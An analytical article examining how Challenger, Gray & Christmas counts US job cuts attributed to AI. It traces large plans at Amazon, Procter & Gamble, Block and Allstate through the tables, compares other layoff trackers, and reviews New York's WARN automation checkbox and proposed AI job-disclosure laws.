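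*11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网, described this in its headline as a coming wave of restructuring at non-technology companies. The evidence for a wave is thin, because Procter & Gamble's plan alone probably makes up between half and three-quarters of November's AI cuts. A single employer can add tens of thousands of announced job cuts to a new industry's total even if few others there follow.

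Another reason for doubt is that the consumer products industry was already cutting jobs heavily before it attributed a large share of the cuts to AI. It also led all industries in August, with 10,057 cuts, which Challenger, Gray & Christmas put down mainly to announcements at Procter & Gamble and Estée Lauder. Challenger recorded only 3,462 AI cuts across the whole economy that month, so at least 65% of the cuts in consumer products had a different stated reason.

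The change in insurance looks a little more real, because insurers' cuts for the year were up 133% on 2025. But they totaled only 13,921, and at most 5,711 of the November AI cuts can have come from insurers. A few more months of data should show whether either industry keeps citing AI.

### How large is this next to all layoffs?

The 142,393 cuts attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026 average about 12,900 a month. JOLTS, the government's survey of hiring and job separations, estimated roughly 1.7 million layoffs and discharges a month in 2025. If layoffs continued at that rate in 2026, AI-attributed cuts would equal about 0.75% of them on average, and a little over 2% in the record month of May.

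李 reported that new claims for unemployment benefits totaled 197,000 in the week ending September 26, 2026, close to the lowest level since 1969. The job cuts attributed to AI in an average month equal about a fifteenth of that week's claims.

The Challenger report counts announced job cuts, and AI accounts for a fifth of those, not a fifth of all layoffs. Announced cuts of every kind averaged only about 63,000 a month in 2026, less than 4% of the monthly JOLTS layoff figure for 2025. There is no basis for applying AI's share of announced cuts to all layoffs, which would give around 350,000 AI layoffs a month, because the millions of layoffs that never make the news happen at different kinds of employers and often for different reasons.

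The small scale also helps explain why the peaks are hard to find in official data. After the October 2025 announcements, Carrier Management (2025) reported that actual layoffs had largely remained low through at least mid-September, the latest point covered by official data before the government shutdown. Economists' estimates from state benefit claims showed no change from what they called a "no hire no fire" labor market. Even if employers had carried out all 31,039 of October's AI cuts at once, that would have added less than 2% to a normal month's layoffs. Ordinary variation in the survey could hide a change that small, so low national layoff figures don't rule out the AI cuts.

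The ratio of AI cuts to layoffs is only a rough guide, because the two sources count different events at different times. Challenger counts a multi-year plan in the month it is announced, while JOLTS counts the dismissals as they occur. If Procter & Gamble eliminated 15,600 jobs evenly over four years, that would be 325 a month, and some of them would never appear in JOLTS because the survey covers only jobs in the United States and the company's plan is worldwide.

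Announced cuts can also include buyouts, retirements and the elimination of vacant positions, which JOLTS doesn't normally count as layoffs. JOLTS layoffs and discharges include people fired for poor performance and seasonal workers whose jobs end as planned, but few of those job losses would be attributed to AI.

Most of these differences make the AI count too high as a measure of dismissals. The main exception is that Challenger misses an unknown number of AI-related layoffs that employers don't announce or don't explain. AI's share of US layoffs could therefore be higher or lower than three-quarters of 1%, which is the share publicly announced and attributed to AI if every announced cut became a layoff.

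## Which companies' announcements make up the totals?

Amazon and Procter & Gamble together probably account for between a fifth and a quarter of the cuts that Challenger attributed to AI from January 2025 to November 2026. This estimate comes from matching companies' announced job cuts to Challenger's tables by industry, state and reason. The reason Challenger assigned to a company's cuts is known only where Challenger stated it or where the figures rule out any other reason. The other classifications are inferred, some with much more confidence than others.

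| Plan | Jobs | All AI-attributed cuts that month | Challenger's classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, October 2025 | 14,000 confirmed, probably 30,000 counted | 31,039 | AI (inferred) |
| Amazon, January 2026 | 16,000 | 7,624 | At least 8,376 not AI (known), probably Restructuring |
| Dow, January 2026 | 4,701 at most | 7,624 | AI (inferred) |
| Block, February 2026 | 4,000 | 4,680 | AI (inferred) |
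| Procter & Gamble, November 2026 | 10,400 to 15,600 | 20,992 | AI (inferred) |
| Allstate, November 2026 | Perhaps 5,000 | 20,992 | AI (inferred) |

A month's total depends much more on the size of its largest plans than on how many plans employers announce. Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracked roughly 350 plans in March 2025 and just under 400 in September (*Job Cuts Surpass 1 Million; Highest October Total Since 2003*, 2025). But the March plans totaled 275,240 cuts, five times September's 54,064, mainly because the federal government was shrinking its workforce.

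### What a large plan looks like in the tables

Challenger named UPS and gave the size of its cuts, so they can be compared with the totals. UPS announced 30,000 cuts in January 2026 after ending its business with Amazon, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cuts Surge in January; Highest January Total Since 2009* (2026). The same release lists 31,243 cuts in transportation and 31,415 in Georgia, where UPS has its headquarters. Georgia had 267 a year earlier. The release also lists 30,784 cuts under "Contract Loss" and fewer than 30,000 under every other reason. Unless Challenger split the UPS cuts between several reasons, it must have recorded them as Contract Loss.

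A very large plan therefore shows up as a jump of similar size in the totals for one industry, one state and one reason. Smaller plans are harder to find this way, because a few thousand job cuts can easily go unnoticed among other employers' cuts.

### Amazon in October 2025

Reuters reported on October 27, 2025, that Amazon was planning to cut as many as 30,000 corporate jobs. The next day Amazon confirmed about 14,000 cuts. In a message to staff, the company called AI the most transformative technology since the internet and argued that it needed fewer layers of management to move quickly, but it didn't identify work that AI had taken over.

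Challenger seems to have counted the 30,000. Its tables for October show what would be left for everyone else under either figure:

| October 2025 total | Left if Amazon counted for 14,000 | Left if Amazon counted for 30,000 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology: 33,281 | 19,281 | 3,281 | 5,639 in September |
| Washington state: 40,108 | 26,108 | 10,108 | About 4,200 a month from January to September |
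| AI: 31,039 | 17,039 | 1,039 | 7,000 in September |

Amazon's cuts belong in the first two rows because the company is based in Washington and Challenger classifies it as a technology company. The October release confirms the classification in its hiring tables, which list 250,000 seasonal jobs at Amazon. Technology is the only industry whose hiring plans that month were large enough to include them.

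If Amazon accounted for 14,000 of October's cuts, other technology companies would have announced 19,281, which is high but possible, since the whole sector averaged about 12,000 a month from January to September. The Washington State total is much harder to explain. Other employers there would have had to announce 26,108 cuts in one month, when the whole state had 37,550 in the previous nine. Employers other than Amazon would also have had to attribute 17,039 cuts to AI in October, almost as many as all employers did from January to September.

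The 30,000 figure also leaves 10,108 cuts in Washington unexplained. That is more than twice the state's monthly average that year, and at least 6,827 of the cuts must have been outside technology. But the alternative requires three unusual coincidences, so 30,000 is by far the better guess. Amazon had also said it might remove more layers in 2026, which may be why Challenger took the larger figure as the size of the whole plan.

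If Challenger counted Amazon's 30,000 cuts and recorded them under one reason, that reason was almost certainly AI. Only Cost-Cutting, with 50,437 cuts, and AI, with 31,039, had totals that large in October. Another large plan seems to account for most of the Cost-Cutting total. Warehousing cuts rose from 984 in September to 47,878 in October, and Georgia had 46,710, which again suggests UPS. A plan of about 46,000 cuts fits only under Cost-Cutting, where it would leave room for about 4,000 more. Amazon's 30,000 would then have to be under AI, where they would make up 97% of the month's total.

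If Amazon's plan were counted as 14,000 cuts, the case for inferring that they were labeled as AI cuts would be weaker, because the totals for Market/Economic Conditions and Closing were also large enough to include them.

Amazon and the Georgia employer together probably announced about half of October's 153,074 cuts. The nearly 450 other plans averaged about 170 jobs each.

### Andy Jassy's denial

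Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors on October 30 that the cuts were due to the company's culture and the layers it had added while growing quickly. He said money had not really driven them, and neither had AI, at least not yet.

Challenger published its October report a week later, on November 6, so it could have taken account of both the denial and the confirmed 14,000. Its tables suggest that it did neither, and the later totals show no sign of a correction. Washington had 77,658 cuts for the year at the end of October and 78,943 at the end of December. Removing 16,000 Amazon jobs would have put the December total well below the October figure, unless other employers in the state had announced about as many cuts in the last two months. Challenger also carried the technology total over into November unchanged.

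If the 2025 total includes 30,000 cuts at Amazon, they make up 55% of the year's 54,836 AI-attributed cuts. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, denied that AI was the cause, though his denial isn't proof and covered only the present. More than half of the 2025 total may therefore be based on a general remark about AI in a message that was mostly about management layers.

Replacing 30,000 with the confirmed 14,000 would reduce the AI total to 15,039 for October and 38,836 for the year. AI would fall from second to fourth among the reasons for October's job cuts. AI-attributed cuts from January to November 2026 would be up 268% on 2025 instead of 160%, so the apparent overcount isn't a reason to think the growth since then is exaggerated.

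### Amazon in January 2026

Amazon announced another 16,000 cuts in January 2026. Employers attributed only 7,624 cuts to AI that month, so at least 8,376 of Amazon's must have been recorded under other reasons. Nothing else about how Amazon's cuts were classified is certain.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas most likely counted Amazon's cuts under Restructuring. The firm wrote that Amazon was restructuring its layers of management, and the category's 20,044 cuts were enough to include the whole plan. The only other category large enough was Market/Economic Conditions, with 28,392, since UPS accounted for nearly all of Contract Loss. Andy Challenger noted that Jassy had said AI would cost jobs in the coming years, but thought this cut was "due more to over hiring and reducing layers than to the new technology".

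Jassy had given much the same explanation for the October cuts. If the inferences above are correct, Challenger recorded two parts of the same reduction, three months apart, under different reasons. The firm may have been following the wording of each announcement, or its staff may have become more sceptical about Amazon and AI. Andy Challenger's comment sounds like a judgement about the real cause, which the firm's method does not require.

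Amazon's two confirmed cuts, 14,000 and 16,000, add up to the 30,000 that the press had reported in October. Challenger probably counted 30,000 the first time and 16,000 the second. If so, the data include about 16,000 of these jobs twice, under AI in 2025 and under another reason in 2026.

Most of January's AI total seems to come from Dow, the chemical manufacturer. Chemical companies announced 4,701 cuts that month, mainly because of one plan at Dow, which cited a shift to AI and automation. Challenger didn't state which reason it recorded for Dow, but it was probably AI. If so, Dow could account for up to 62% of January's AI-attributed cuts.

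### Block in February

The payments company Block announced on February 26, 2026, that it was cutting 4,000 employees, nearly half its workforce. It described the cuts as a bet on AI changing labor productivity, according to an update to Bloomberg Government's *Companies Are Warming Up to Saying AI Is the Reason* (2025).

Employers attributed 4,680 job cuts to AI in February. If that total includes Block's 4,000, Block accounts for 85% of it and all other employers combined for only 680 cuts. Block made AI central to its explanation, so under Challenger's usual practice it would be strange to record its cuts under any other reason. The totals alone can't confirm this, because employers announced 48,307 cuts in February and Block's could be among those recorded under other reasons.

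Block attributed its cuts to AI much more clearly than Amazon, which mentioned AI as part of the background. Block presented AI as the reason it could operate with about half as many people. At least some of its 4,000 job cuts seem to be anticipatory, since a company doesn't usually know in advance whether it can run on half its workforce.

In a busier month such as May 2026, a plan to cut 4,000 jobs would have made up only about a tenth of the AI total.

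### Atlassian, Meta and the spring of 2026

March, April and May accounted for 75,410 AI-attributed cuts, more than half of the year's total. These cuts are the hardest to trace to particular companies.

中财网 lists the software company Atlassian with Block and Snap among the technology companies that announced large AI-related cuts in 2026. Atlassian announced its cuts in March. Challenger's AI total for that month was large enough to include them, but at least 3,379 technology cuts had another recorded reason, so it is an inference that Challenger recorded Atlassian's cuts as AI. It is also unclear how many of the jobs Challenger counted, because Atlassian was founded in Australia and has many employees outside the United States.

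Meta was among the large technology companies that cut jobs in April and May. Whether its cuts are in the AI total depends partly on the month in which Challenger counted them. In April, Challenger attributed at least 11,871 of the 33,361 technology cuts to reasons other than AI, so a technology company could have announced 8,000 cuts that month without any of them being in the AI total.

A large technology layoff plan announced in May was probably counted under AI, at least if the company mentioned AI. Employers attributed 38,579 cuts to AI that month, while technology companies announced 38,242 for all reasons. If 8,000 of the technology cuts were not counted under AI, other industries must have supplied at least 8,337 of the AI-attributed cuts. Financial technology companies, which Challenger counts separately, could have supplied up to 5,731, and Blumenfeld wrote that they cited AI for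 "the bulk" of their cuts that month. The rest would have had to come from industries where employers weren't yet citing AI much. The tables give little indication of how a plan announced in April was counted.

The May figures also show that some technology companies still gave other reasons for their cuts. If more than half of the financial technology cuts were attributed to AI, at least 2,500 technology cuts were not.

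The spring totals probably depend less on any one company than those of October 2025 did. After Amazon's announcement, technology cuts fell from 33,281 in October to 12,377 in November and 909 in December. In 2026 they stayed above 15,000 every month from March to June. A single plan can't produce that pattern under Challenger's rules, so several large employers must have announced cuts one after another. Andy Challenger said in the May release that technology was the main industry citing AI, but Blumenfeld named no companies there.

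Amazon, Block and Procter & Gamble together can account for about a quarter of the job cuts attributed to AI, so most came from other employers. The three companies' share varies by month, from none of the cuts to most of them.

### Procter & Gamble in November

Procter & Gamble announced at an investor event on November 19, 2026, that it plans to cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply jobs by 2030. The plan is part of a programme meant to save up to $10 billion over four financial years, according to Business Quarter's *P&G targets major manufacturing workforce reductions* (2026).

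Luc Reynaert, who runs Procter & Gamble's product supply, talked mainly about automation. Morningstar's report of the event describes Supply 3.0, a long-running programme to digitise and automate the company's supply chain and train employees to use the new tools. Reynaert said the results would depend largely on having employees who know how to expand and improve these systems. The report doesn't mention AI. However, an article in Human Resources Director lists AI among the reasons the company gave for the cuts. Andy Challenger also named the company as an employer citing AI, in a radio interview summarised in 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026).

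The interview makes it more likely that Challenger recorded the plan under AI, but this is still an inference. AI may have been one of several reasons for the programme, which also includes robots, ordinary software and lower supply-chain costs. If Challenger recorded the whole plan under AI, it attributed every job cut in the plan to AI, however small AI's part was.

The number that Challenger counted is uncertain too. The top of the implied range, 15,600, comes close to Ohio's total of 15,790, which makes it tempting to assume that Challenger used it. But it would leave very few cuts for the rest of the state:

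| If Challenger counted | Left for the rest of Ohio | Left for the rest of consumer products |
|---|---|---|
| 10,400 | 5,390 | 6,407 |
| 13,000 | 2,790 | 3,807 |
| 15,600 | 190 | 1,207 |
| *Actual totals in November 2025* | *1,380* | *2,304* |

If the figure were about 14,500, Ohio and the consumer products industry would each have had roughly as many other cuts as a year earlier. This suggests a number in the upper half of the range, but it is only a rough guide because Ohio could have had fewer other cuts that month. The range itself may be too low, since it is based on the 52,000 employees that Trend reported, while the plan also includes contractors.

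Whichever figure Challenger used, the jobs are spread over 35 countries and several years. If it counted 15,600 and a third of the jobs are in the United States, the American part would be 5,200 jobs, or about 108 a month over four years. The November report would still include all 15,600, making the month's AI total 20,992 instead of the 10,592 it would be with only the American jobs. The one-third share is an illustration, but with any realistic share, the number counted in November would be far larger than the number of Americans who lose a job in any month of the plan.

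A cut of 20% to 30% over four years averages 5% to 7.5% of the original jobs per year, and attrition could cover part of that.

Whether Challenger counts a job cut can depend more on where the company is based than on where the jobs are. In September 2025 the German airline Lufthansa said it would eliminate 4,000 administrative positions by the end of the decade, and gave "the increased use of artificial intelligence" as one reason, according to Bloomberg Government. Like Procter & Gamble's plan, Lufthansa's has a target several years away and mentions AI among other reasons. But Challenger counts cuts by employers based in the United States, so its figures presumably exclude Lufthansa's jobs, though they apparently include Procter & Gamble's factory jobs in Europe or Asia.

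### Allstate

Allstate, an Illinois insurer, also cited AI as a factor in its job cuts that month. 中财网 describes a project to use AI to make the company more efficient, along with plans to reduce staff. Challenger's commentary doesn't give a number for Allstate, but the tables allow a rough estimate.

Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November 2026, about 4,900 more than their January to October average of about 820 a month. Illinois had 7,160 cuts, according to Blumenfeld, about 5,200 more than its 2025 monthly average of just under 2,000. Both increases would be expected if Allstate announced around 5,000 cuts and Challenger assigned them to Allstate's home state. This inference is weaker than the one for Amazon, because several smaller insurers and a few unrelated Illinois employers could produce the same totals. If Challenger counts all of Allstate's cuts as insurance, they can't exceed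 5,711.

If Allstate did announce about 5,000 cuts, and Challenger counted 13,000 to 15,600 for Procter & Gamble, the two companies account for about 18,000 to 20,600 of November's 20,992 AI-attributed cuts. That leaves about 400 to 3,000 for all other employers, including the technology companies that Andy Challenger said were still citing AI. The remainder may therefore be close to October's total of 1,265.

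## What do other trackers and government notices show?

Most other trackers report more AI-related job cuts than Challenger does, because they cover more countries or apply looser rules. But employers have rarely cited automation when governments asked about layoffs. New York added a question about automation to its layoff notices in March 2025, and none of the 162 employers that filed notices over roughly the next year answered yes. Until 2013, a federal programme asked employers the reasons for large layoffs, and they very rarely named automation.

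### Trackers that rely on announcements

The closest equivalent to Challenger's AI row is a list on Programs.com, a website about degree courses. Duarte (2025), in *List of Companies Announcing AI-Driven Layoffs*, counted 172,871 job cuts at 37 companies in 2026, as of an October 2 update. The list covers all industries and countries. Under its stated rule, a layoff counts only if a company disclosure, earnings call or major news report directly names AI or automation as a driver. Like Challenger, Duarte counts a multi-year plan in full when the company announces it.

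Layoffs.fyi, probably the best-known tracker, covers only technology companies. NerdWallet's *Meta to Cut 10% of Workforce in Latest AI-Driven Tech Layoffs* (2026) gives its totals as 152,922 layoffs in 2024 and 122,549 in 2025. These totals include layoffs for every reason, so they are comparable with Challenger's technology figures but not with its count of job cuts attributed to AI.

Two other counts cover technology companies worldwide and do give a figure for AI. TechNode Global (2026) tied 69,840 of 245,000 cuts in 2025 to AI adoption and automation. The website TradingPlatforms linked 90,065 of 160,377 cuts in 2026 to AI, according to Oman Observer's *Global tech workforce shrinks by over 156,000 jobs* (2026). Judging by the article's full-year projection, that count ran to about mid-July.

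| Tracker | Coverage | Rule for calling a cut AI-related | Period | AI-related cuts | All cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | US-based employers, all industries | Employer ties the cut to AI | 2025 | 54,836 | 1,206,374 |
| Challenger | Same | Same | January–September 2026 | 120,136 | 573,195 |
| Programs.com | Worldwide, all industries | AI or automation named as a driver | 2025 | 150,606 | No total |
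| Programs.com | Same | Same | 2026 to October 2 | 172,871 | No total |
| TechNode Global | Worldwide, technology | Tied to AI adoption and automation | 2025 | 69,840 | 245,000 |
| TradingPlatforms | Worldwide, technology | Restructuring, automation or reorganisation linked to AI | 2026 to about mid-July | 90,065 | 160,377 |
| Layoffs.fyi | Worldwide, technology | No AI total | 2025 | No total | 122,549 |

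All of these trackers depend on the same company statements and press coverage, so agreement among them isn't independent confirmation. Some may also share data, since the 245,000 total for 2025 appears in both the TechNode Global and TradingPlatforms figures. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *184K global tech layoffs in 2025 to date* (2025) appears to use an earlier count from the same series. It reports that about 27.3% of cuts were related to AI by late October, close to TechNode Global's 28.5% for the whole year.

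*Congressional Report into AI's Impact on American Jobs (2025)*, from Rep. Foushee's office, takes its total of 54,694 AI-related job losses from Challenger's figure for January to November 2025, so the total is not an independent count. The report also lists companies whose layoffs it links to AI, based on news reports. Even at the low end of each range, those companies' cuts add up to about 118,000, more than twice the report's own total. The largest entry is UPS, with nearly 48,000 cuts under a turnaround plan. The list also includes roughly 600 people in Meta's AI unit and over 200 AI workers at Google, who worked on AI and were not replaced by it.

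### Why the totals differ

Part of the gap between Programs.com and Challenger is geographic. Duarte's list includes the British bank HSBC, the Indian IT company TCS and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. Challenger presumably leaves these companies out because they are based abroad.

The 2024 figures show that the rules for attributing a cut to AI matter at least as much. Duarte counted 42,698 AI-related cuts that year at eight companies, including a 20,000-job target at Citigroup and 12,500 cuts at Dell, both American companies. But Challenger attributed only 12,742 cuts to AI in 2024, so it can't have attributed the whole Citigroup plan to AI. It almost certainly didn't attribute Dell's cuts to AI either, since that would have left only 242 for all other companies. The two trackers disagree about why these companies cut jobs, or at least about whether the companies blamed AI clearly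 enough.

Some entries on Duarte's list don't seem to fit its rule. The entry for ASML, which cut 1,700 jobs, mentions AI only as the source of the company's record orders, and quotes the chief financial officer as saying ASML was making changes "at a moment of strength". The list also includes about 11,000 cuts at the consulting company Accenture in September 2025, because its chief executive said the company was parting with people it couldn't retrain quickly enough. That explanation is about the skills Accenture wants, not about AI doing its employees' work. Challenger attributed 7,000 cuts to AI that month, too few to include Accenture's.

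The technology trackers are similarly broad. TradingPlatforms includes restructuring and organisational changes linked to AI, which would cover a company that dismisses salespeople to pay for data centres. TechNode Global's early count for 2026 included 675 cuts at Pinterest, which was shifting its strategy towards AI. Those cuts would be budget reallocation if Pinterest made them mainly to free money for the new strategy.

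Trackers can also count the same company's cuts in different years. Duarte counts 14,000 Amazon cuts in 2025 and 16,000 in 2026, matching what the company confirmed. Challenger probably counted 30,000 Amazon cuts under AI in 2025, and recorded at least half of the later 16,000 under other reasons. Challenger's 2025 AI figure for Amazon is therefore probably higher than Duarte's, although its 2025 AI total for all companies is only about a third of Duarte's.

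Duarte's total was 3.4 times Challenger's in 2024 and 2.7 times in 2025, but only 1.4 times in the first nine months of 2026. In those nine months, Challenger's AI count reached more than double its total for all of 2025, while Duarte's exceeded its 2025 total by 15%. The gap probably narrowed partly because employers have become more willing to name AI. Under a loose rule, many of their planned cuts would have been counted anyway, but Challenger attributes cuts to AI only once the employer mentions it. If so, Challenger's AI count has grown faster than the number of cuts that have something to do with AI. The evidence is fairly weak, because Duarte's 2026 total comes from only 37 companies and depends on which ones the list includes.

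Trackers that cover technology companies worldwide do not report many more job cuts than Challenger does for US-based ones. For the first half of 2026, the TradingPlatforms total was 156,975, only 13% above Challenger's 139,156. For 2025, the Layoffs.fyi total was about 30,000 lower than Challenger's. Amazon could explain half of that difference if Layoffs.fyi counted only the 14,000 cuts the company confirmed. Challenger also appears to include American companies' overseas jobs, which makes its coverage closer to that of the worldwide trackers.

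Layoffs.fyi shows technology layoffs falling 20% from 2024 to 2025, while Challenger's figures through October, as cited by Foushee's office, show a 17% rise. Layoffs.fyi also shows the number of companies making cuts falling from 551 to 257, so the average cut per company grew from about 280 people to 480. By the spring of 2026 the average was above 900, with 92,000 layoffs at 98 companies. As layoffs concentrate in fewer companies, a tracker's total depends more on how it treats each large plan.

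### New York's question about automation

New York asks employers directly about automation. In January 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul told the state's labor department to collect more data from employers that file WARN notices, the legally required warnings of large layoffs. Since March 2025, the form has included a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). TheWrap's *New York Becomes First State to Require Employers Disclose* explained that employers who tick the box then specify on a second screen whether the technology was AI or something else.

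In roughly the first year, New York received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, covering nearly 28,300 workers, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*. None gave AI as a reason. In May 2026, National Law Review reported that still no employer had cited AI or other automation. Employers gave reasons such as economic circumstances, the end of a contract, bankruptcy, a sale of the business or relocation.

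The latest report, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026), also said on December 3 that no notice had cited AI "in the year since" New York made the change. But the change was 21 months old by then, and Giella didn't give the number of notices, so Giella may have repeated the earlier count. New York doesn't appear to have reworded the question in the meantime.

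Amazon is very likely among the employers that left the box blank after mentioning AI in public. Its October 2025 cuts included nearly 700 jobs in New York City, according to Foushee's office. *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) explained that the state requires a notice for a mass layoff of 250 or more full-time employees. Amazon should therefore have filed one that autumn, and no employer that filed answered yes. Any other company that cited AI in public and then filed a notice in New York during that period would also have left the box blank.

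The zero in the New York notices is less surprising than it looks, at least for the first year. If AI's share of the cuts in those notices matched its share of Challenger's 2025 cuts (4.5%, or 6% without the DOGE cuts), it would account for roughly 1,300 to 1,700 workers. But a few large plans made up most of Challenger's 2025 AI total, so a year of notices from one state might include only one or two employers that had named AI.

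The spring of 2026, when AI was the most cited reason for job cuts in Challenger's reports, would be a better test. If New York employers filed hundreds of notices in those months and none ticked the box, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The zero would be much more informative if it were published with a current count of notices and employers.

### How a blank box and a press statement can both be accurate

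A company can cite AI to investors and leave the box blank without contradicting itself, because the form covers particular layoffs in New York, while a press statement usually describes the whole company. For example, AI may have taken over work in a Seattle office but had nothing to do with layoffs in Manhattan.

The time frame can also differ. The state asks whether technology contributed to upcoming layoffs. An employer cutting jobs in anticipation of AI could reasonably answer that no technology has yet replaced anyone. According to Duarte, a senior Amazon executive pointed to AI advances as one reason the company could operate with fewer people. But if Andy Jassy's denial was accurate, Amazon was correct to leave the box blank.

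Budget reallocation is even harder to fit on the form. Suppose a company dismisses 300 people and spends their salaries on computer chips. It can truthfully tell investors that the cuts are part of its AI strategy and also say that it automated nobody's work. Challenger could record the cuts under AI, while New York would receive a notice citing economic circumstances.

The question is also vague. National Law Review noted that the state hasn't clearly defined "technological innovation or automation", and that employers may not know whether AI has to be the only reason or just one of several. They may even doubt that they have to answer. Gutstein and Uddin described the checkbox as mandatory, but the state added it to the form without amending the WARN statute, so TheWrap's description of the change as a new law is misleading.

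These explanations show that an employer can honestly leave the box blank, but some employers may be failing to report layoffs to which AI contributed. Michael Goldfarb, an employment attorney who runs the company Guardian HR, told Giella that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". The New York count can't distinguish honest blanks from unreported AI layoffs, because the state has no obvious way to check an answer.

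### What employers told the federal government until 2013

The United States once had a much better system for asking employers why they laid people off. Under the Mass Layoff Statistics programme, state agencies searched unemployment insurance records for employers with at least 50 new claims against them in five weeks. They then asked each employer whether the layoffs had lasted more than 30 days, how many people had lost their jobs and what the economic reason was. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Extended Mass Layoffs in 2012* (2013) has the last full year of results.

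Employers hardly ever named automation:

| Reason given by private nonfarm employers, 2012 | Layoff events | Workers separated | Share of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business demand | 2,345 | 461,328 | 36.7% |
| Seasonal | 2,217 | 402,445 | 32.0% |
| Reorganisation or restructuring | 241 | 44,088 | 3.5% |
| Cost control or higher profitability | 187 | 32,017 | 2.5% |
| Automation or technological advances | 10 | 1,613 | 0.1% |
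| Employer refused to say or didn't know | 1,000 | 198,255 | 15.8% |
| All reasons, including others | 6,500 | 1,257,212 | 100% |

The two previous years were similar, with nine events in 2010 and eight in 2011. Over the three years, employers attributed 3,719 of 3.6 million job losses to automation, about one in a thousand. At the 2012 rate of one event in 650, about one of New York's 750 notices would be expected to name automation. Events and notices aren't quite equivalent, since one layoff can produce several notices, but a count of zero would not have been unusual at that rate.

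These figures can't show how often AI eliminates jobs in 2026, because the technology was so different. They also don't show that automation was unimportant in 2012. Automation often reduces employment gradually, as employers leave vacant posts unfilled, but the programme counted only bursts of 50 or more claims. An employer that installed new machines during a slump could also have blamed its layoffs on weak demand. Employers that refused to give a reason or didn't know it accounted for over 120 times as many job losses as those that named automation.

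Its method, though, had several advantages over Challenger's. It started from claims for unemployment benefits, so it could find layoffs that no newspaper had reported. The agencies checked that the layoffs had happened and asked every private nonfarm employer the same questions. They could also follow the dismissed workers through the benefits system. In 2012, those who claimed benefits after a mass layoff received them for an average of 1.8 months. Challenger has no comparable data on what happens to workers after an announcement.

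The programme also had a way to record layoffs with several causes. Besides the main economic reason, interviewers asked whether the employer had moved work to another location or company and, if so, "How many of the layoffs were a result of this relocation?" A similar question about AI would let a company say that weak demand was its main reason for cutting 1,000 jobs but that AI accounted for 150 of them, a breakdown that Challenger's tables don't provide.

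But the programme still relied on what employers said, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics warned that some employers might be unable or unwilling to give correct information. A revived version would be better at finding layoffs than at establishing their causes.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics ended its mass layoff programme to save money, not because of the programme's quality. Across-the-board federal spending cuts in March 2013 forced the bureau to save more than $30 million by the end of September, and it dropped two programmes, including this one. The last monthly figures, published that June, covered 1,301 mass layoffs and 127,821 benefit claimants in May (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2013).

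### Laws and bills that would require reports

Several states and members of Congress want employers to report AI's effects on jobs. Their proposals use different tests, so a layoff could count under one but not another.

| Measure | When a layoff counts as AI-related | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (federal) | "Substantially due" to AI replacing or automating the worker's functions | Introduced November 2025, not law |
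| New York AI Labor Information Act | Due "in full or in part" to the use of AI | Passed June 2026, awaiting signature in late August |
| New York S8928 | Result "in whole or in part" of AI or automation that replaced or materially altered duties | Introduced January 2026 |
| California SB 951 | AI or other automated technology caused it | Signed September 2026, effective July 2027 |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Connected to AI or other technological change | Signed June 2026, effective October 2026 |

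Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the federal bill on November 5, 2025. The text of the U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) would require publicly traded companies and federal agencies to report to the Department of Labor within 30 days of the end of each quarter. The department would decide by regulation which private companies to include. Each report would give the number of people in the United States whom the employer had:

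- laid off because AI had replaced or automated their functions
- hired because of AI
- started retraining, or helped to retrain, because of AI

It would also give the number of recently occupied positions the employer had decided not to refill because of AI. The department would publish the results within 60 days of the end of each quarter and analyse the net effect on jobs twice a year.

The bill would fix some of the main problems with Challenger's AI row. Procter & Gamble, for example, would report only its American layoffs due to AI, as they happened, rather than a four-year worldwide target. Cuts made to pay for AI wouldn't count unless AI had also taken over the work. The figures would include vacancies left unfilled, though not jobs that a company never created. But the bill doesn't define "substantially" and sets no penalty for companies that fail to report or report inaccurately.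 Without a penalty, the national count could be zero, as New York's was.

The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions the day it was introduced. In June 2026, wtfvote.us' *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) still listed that referral as the latest action. Two Democrats and a Republican introduced a House version in the same month as the Senate bill, according to Giella, who in December described the legislation as still before Congress. If neither chamber acts before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills.

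New York's AI Labor Information Act has got further, passing the state Senate by 38 to 22 and the Assembly by 105 to 35 (Whittaker, 2026, *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*). The bill covers any business operating in the state that is publicly traded or has more than 50 employees (New York State Senate, 2026, *An Act to amend the labor law*). Each business would have to estimate every year how many people it had displaced, hired or chosen not to replace because of AI, and would have to describe how it uses the technology. On August 27, supporters were still urging Governor Hochul to sign the bill (New York State Senate, 2026, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*). Giella's December article on state disclosure rules doesn't mention the act.

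A narrower New York bill, S8928, would put the question about AI into the WARN statute. It would also set up a two-year pilot to evaluate the accuracy of employers' answers, according to LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S08928* (2026). The current form badly needs such a check. The proposed automation displacement protection act would go furthest, requiring employers to list the tasks they planned to automate and name the supplier of the AI system, according to National Law Review. Similar details about the Montefiore nurses came out only because their union objected.

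California and Connecticut have already changed their rules. California's law requires extra disclosures when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, relocation or termination, but does not change the size thresholds, 60-day notice period or penalties, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026). The state will also publish a quarterly summary of these displacements, Giella reported. The first summaries will appear in the second half of 2027 at the earliest. They should be a much better test than New York's checkbox because many of the technology companies that cite AI are in California. Connecticut's rule took effect only in October 2026.

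### The main objections

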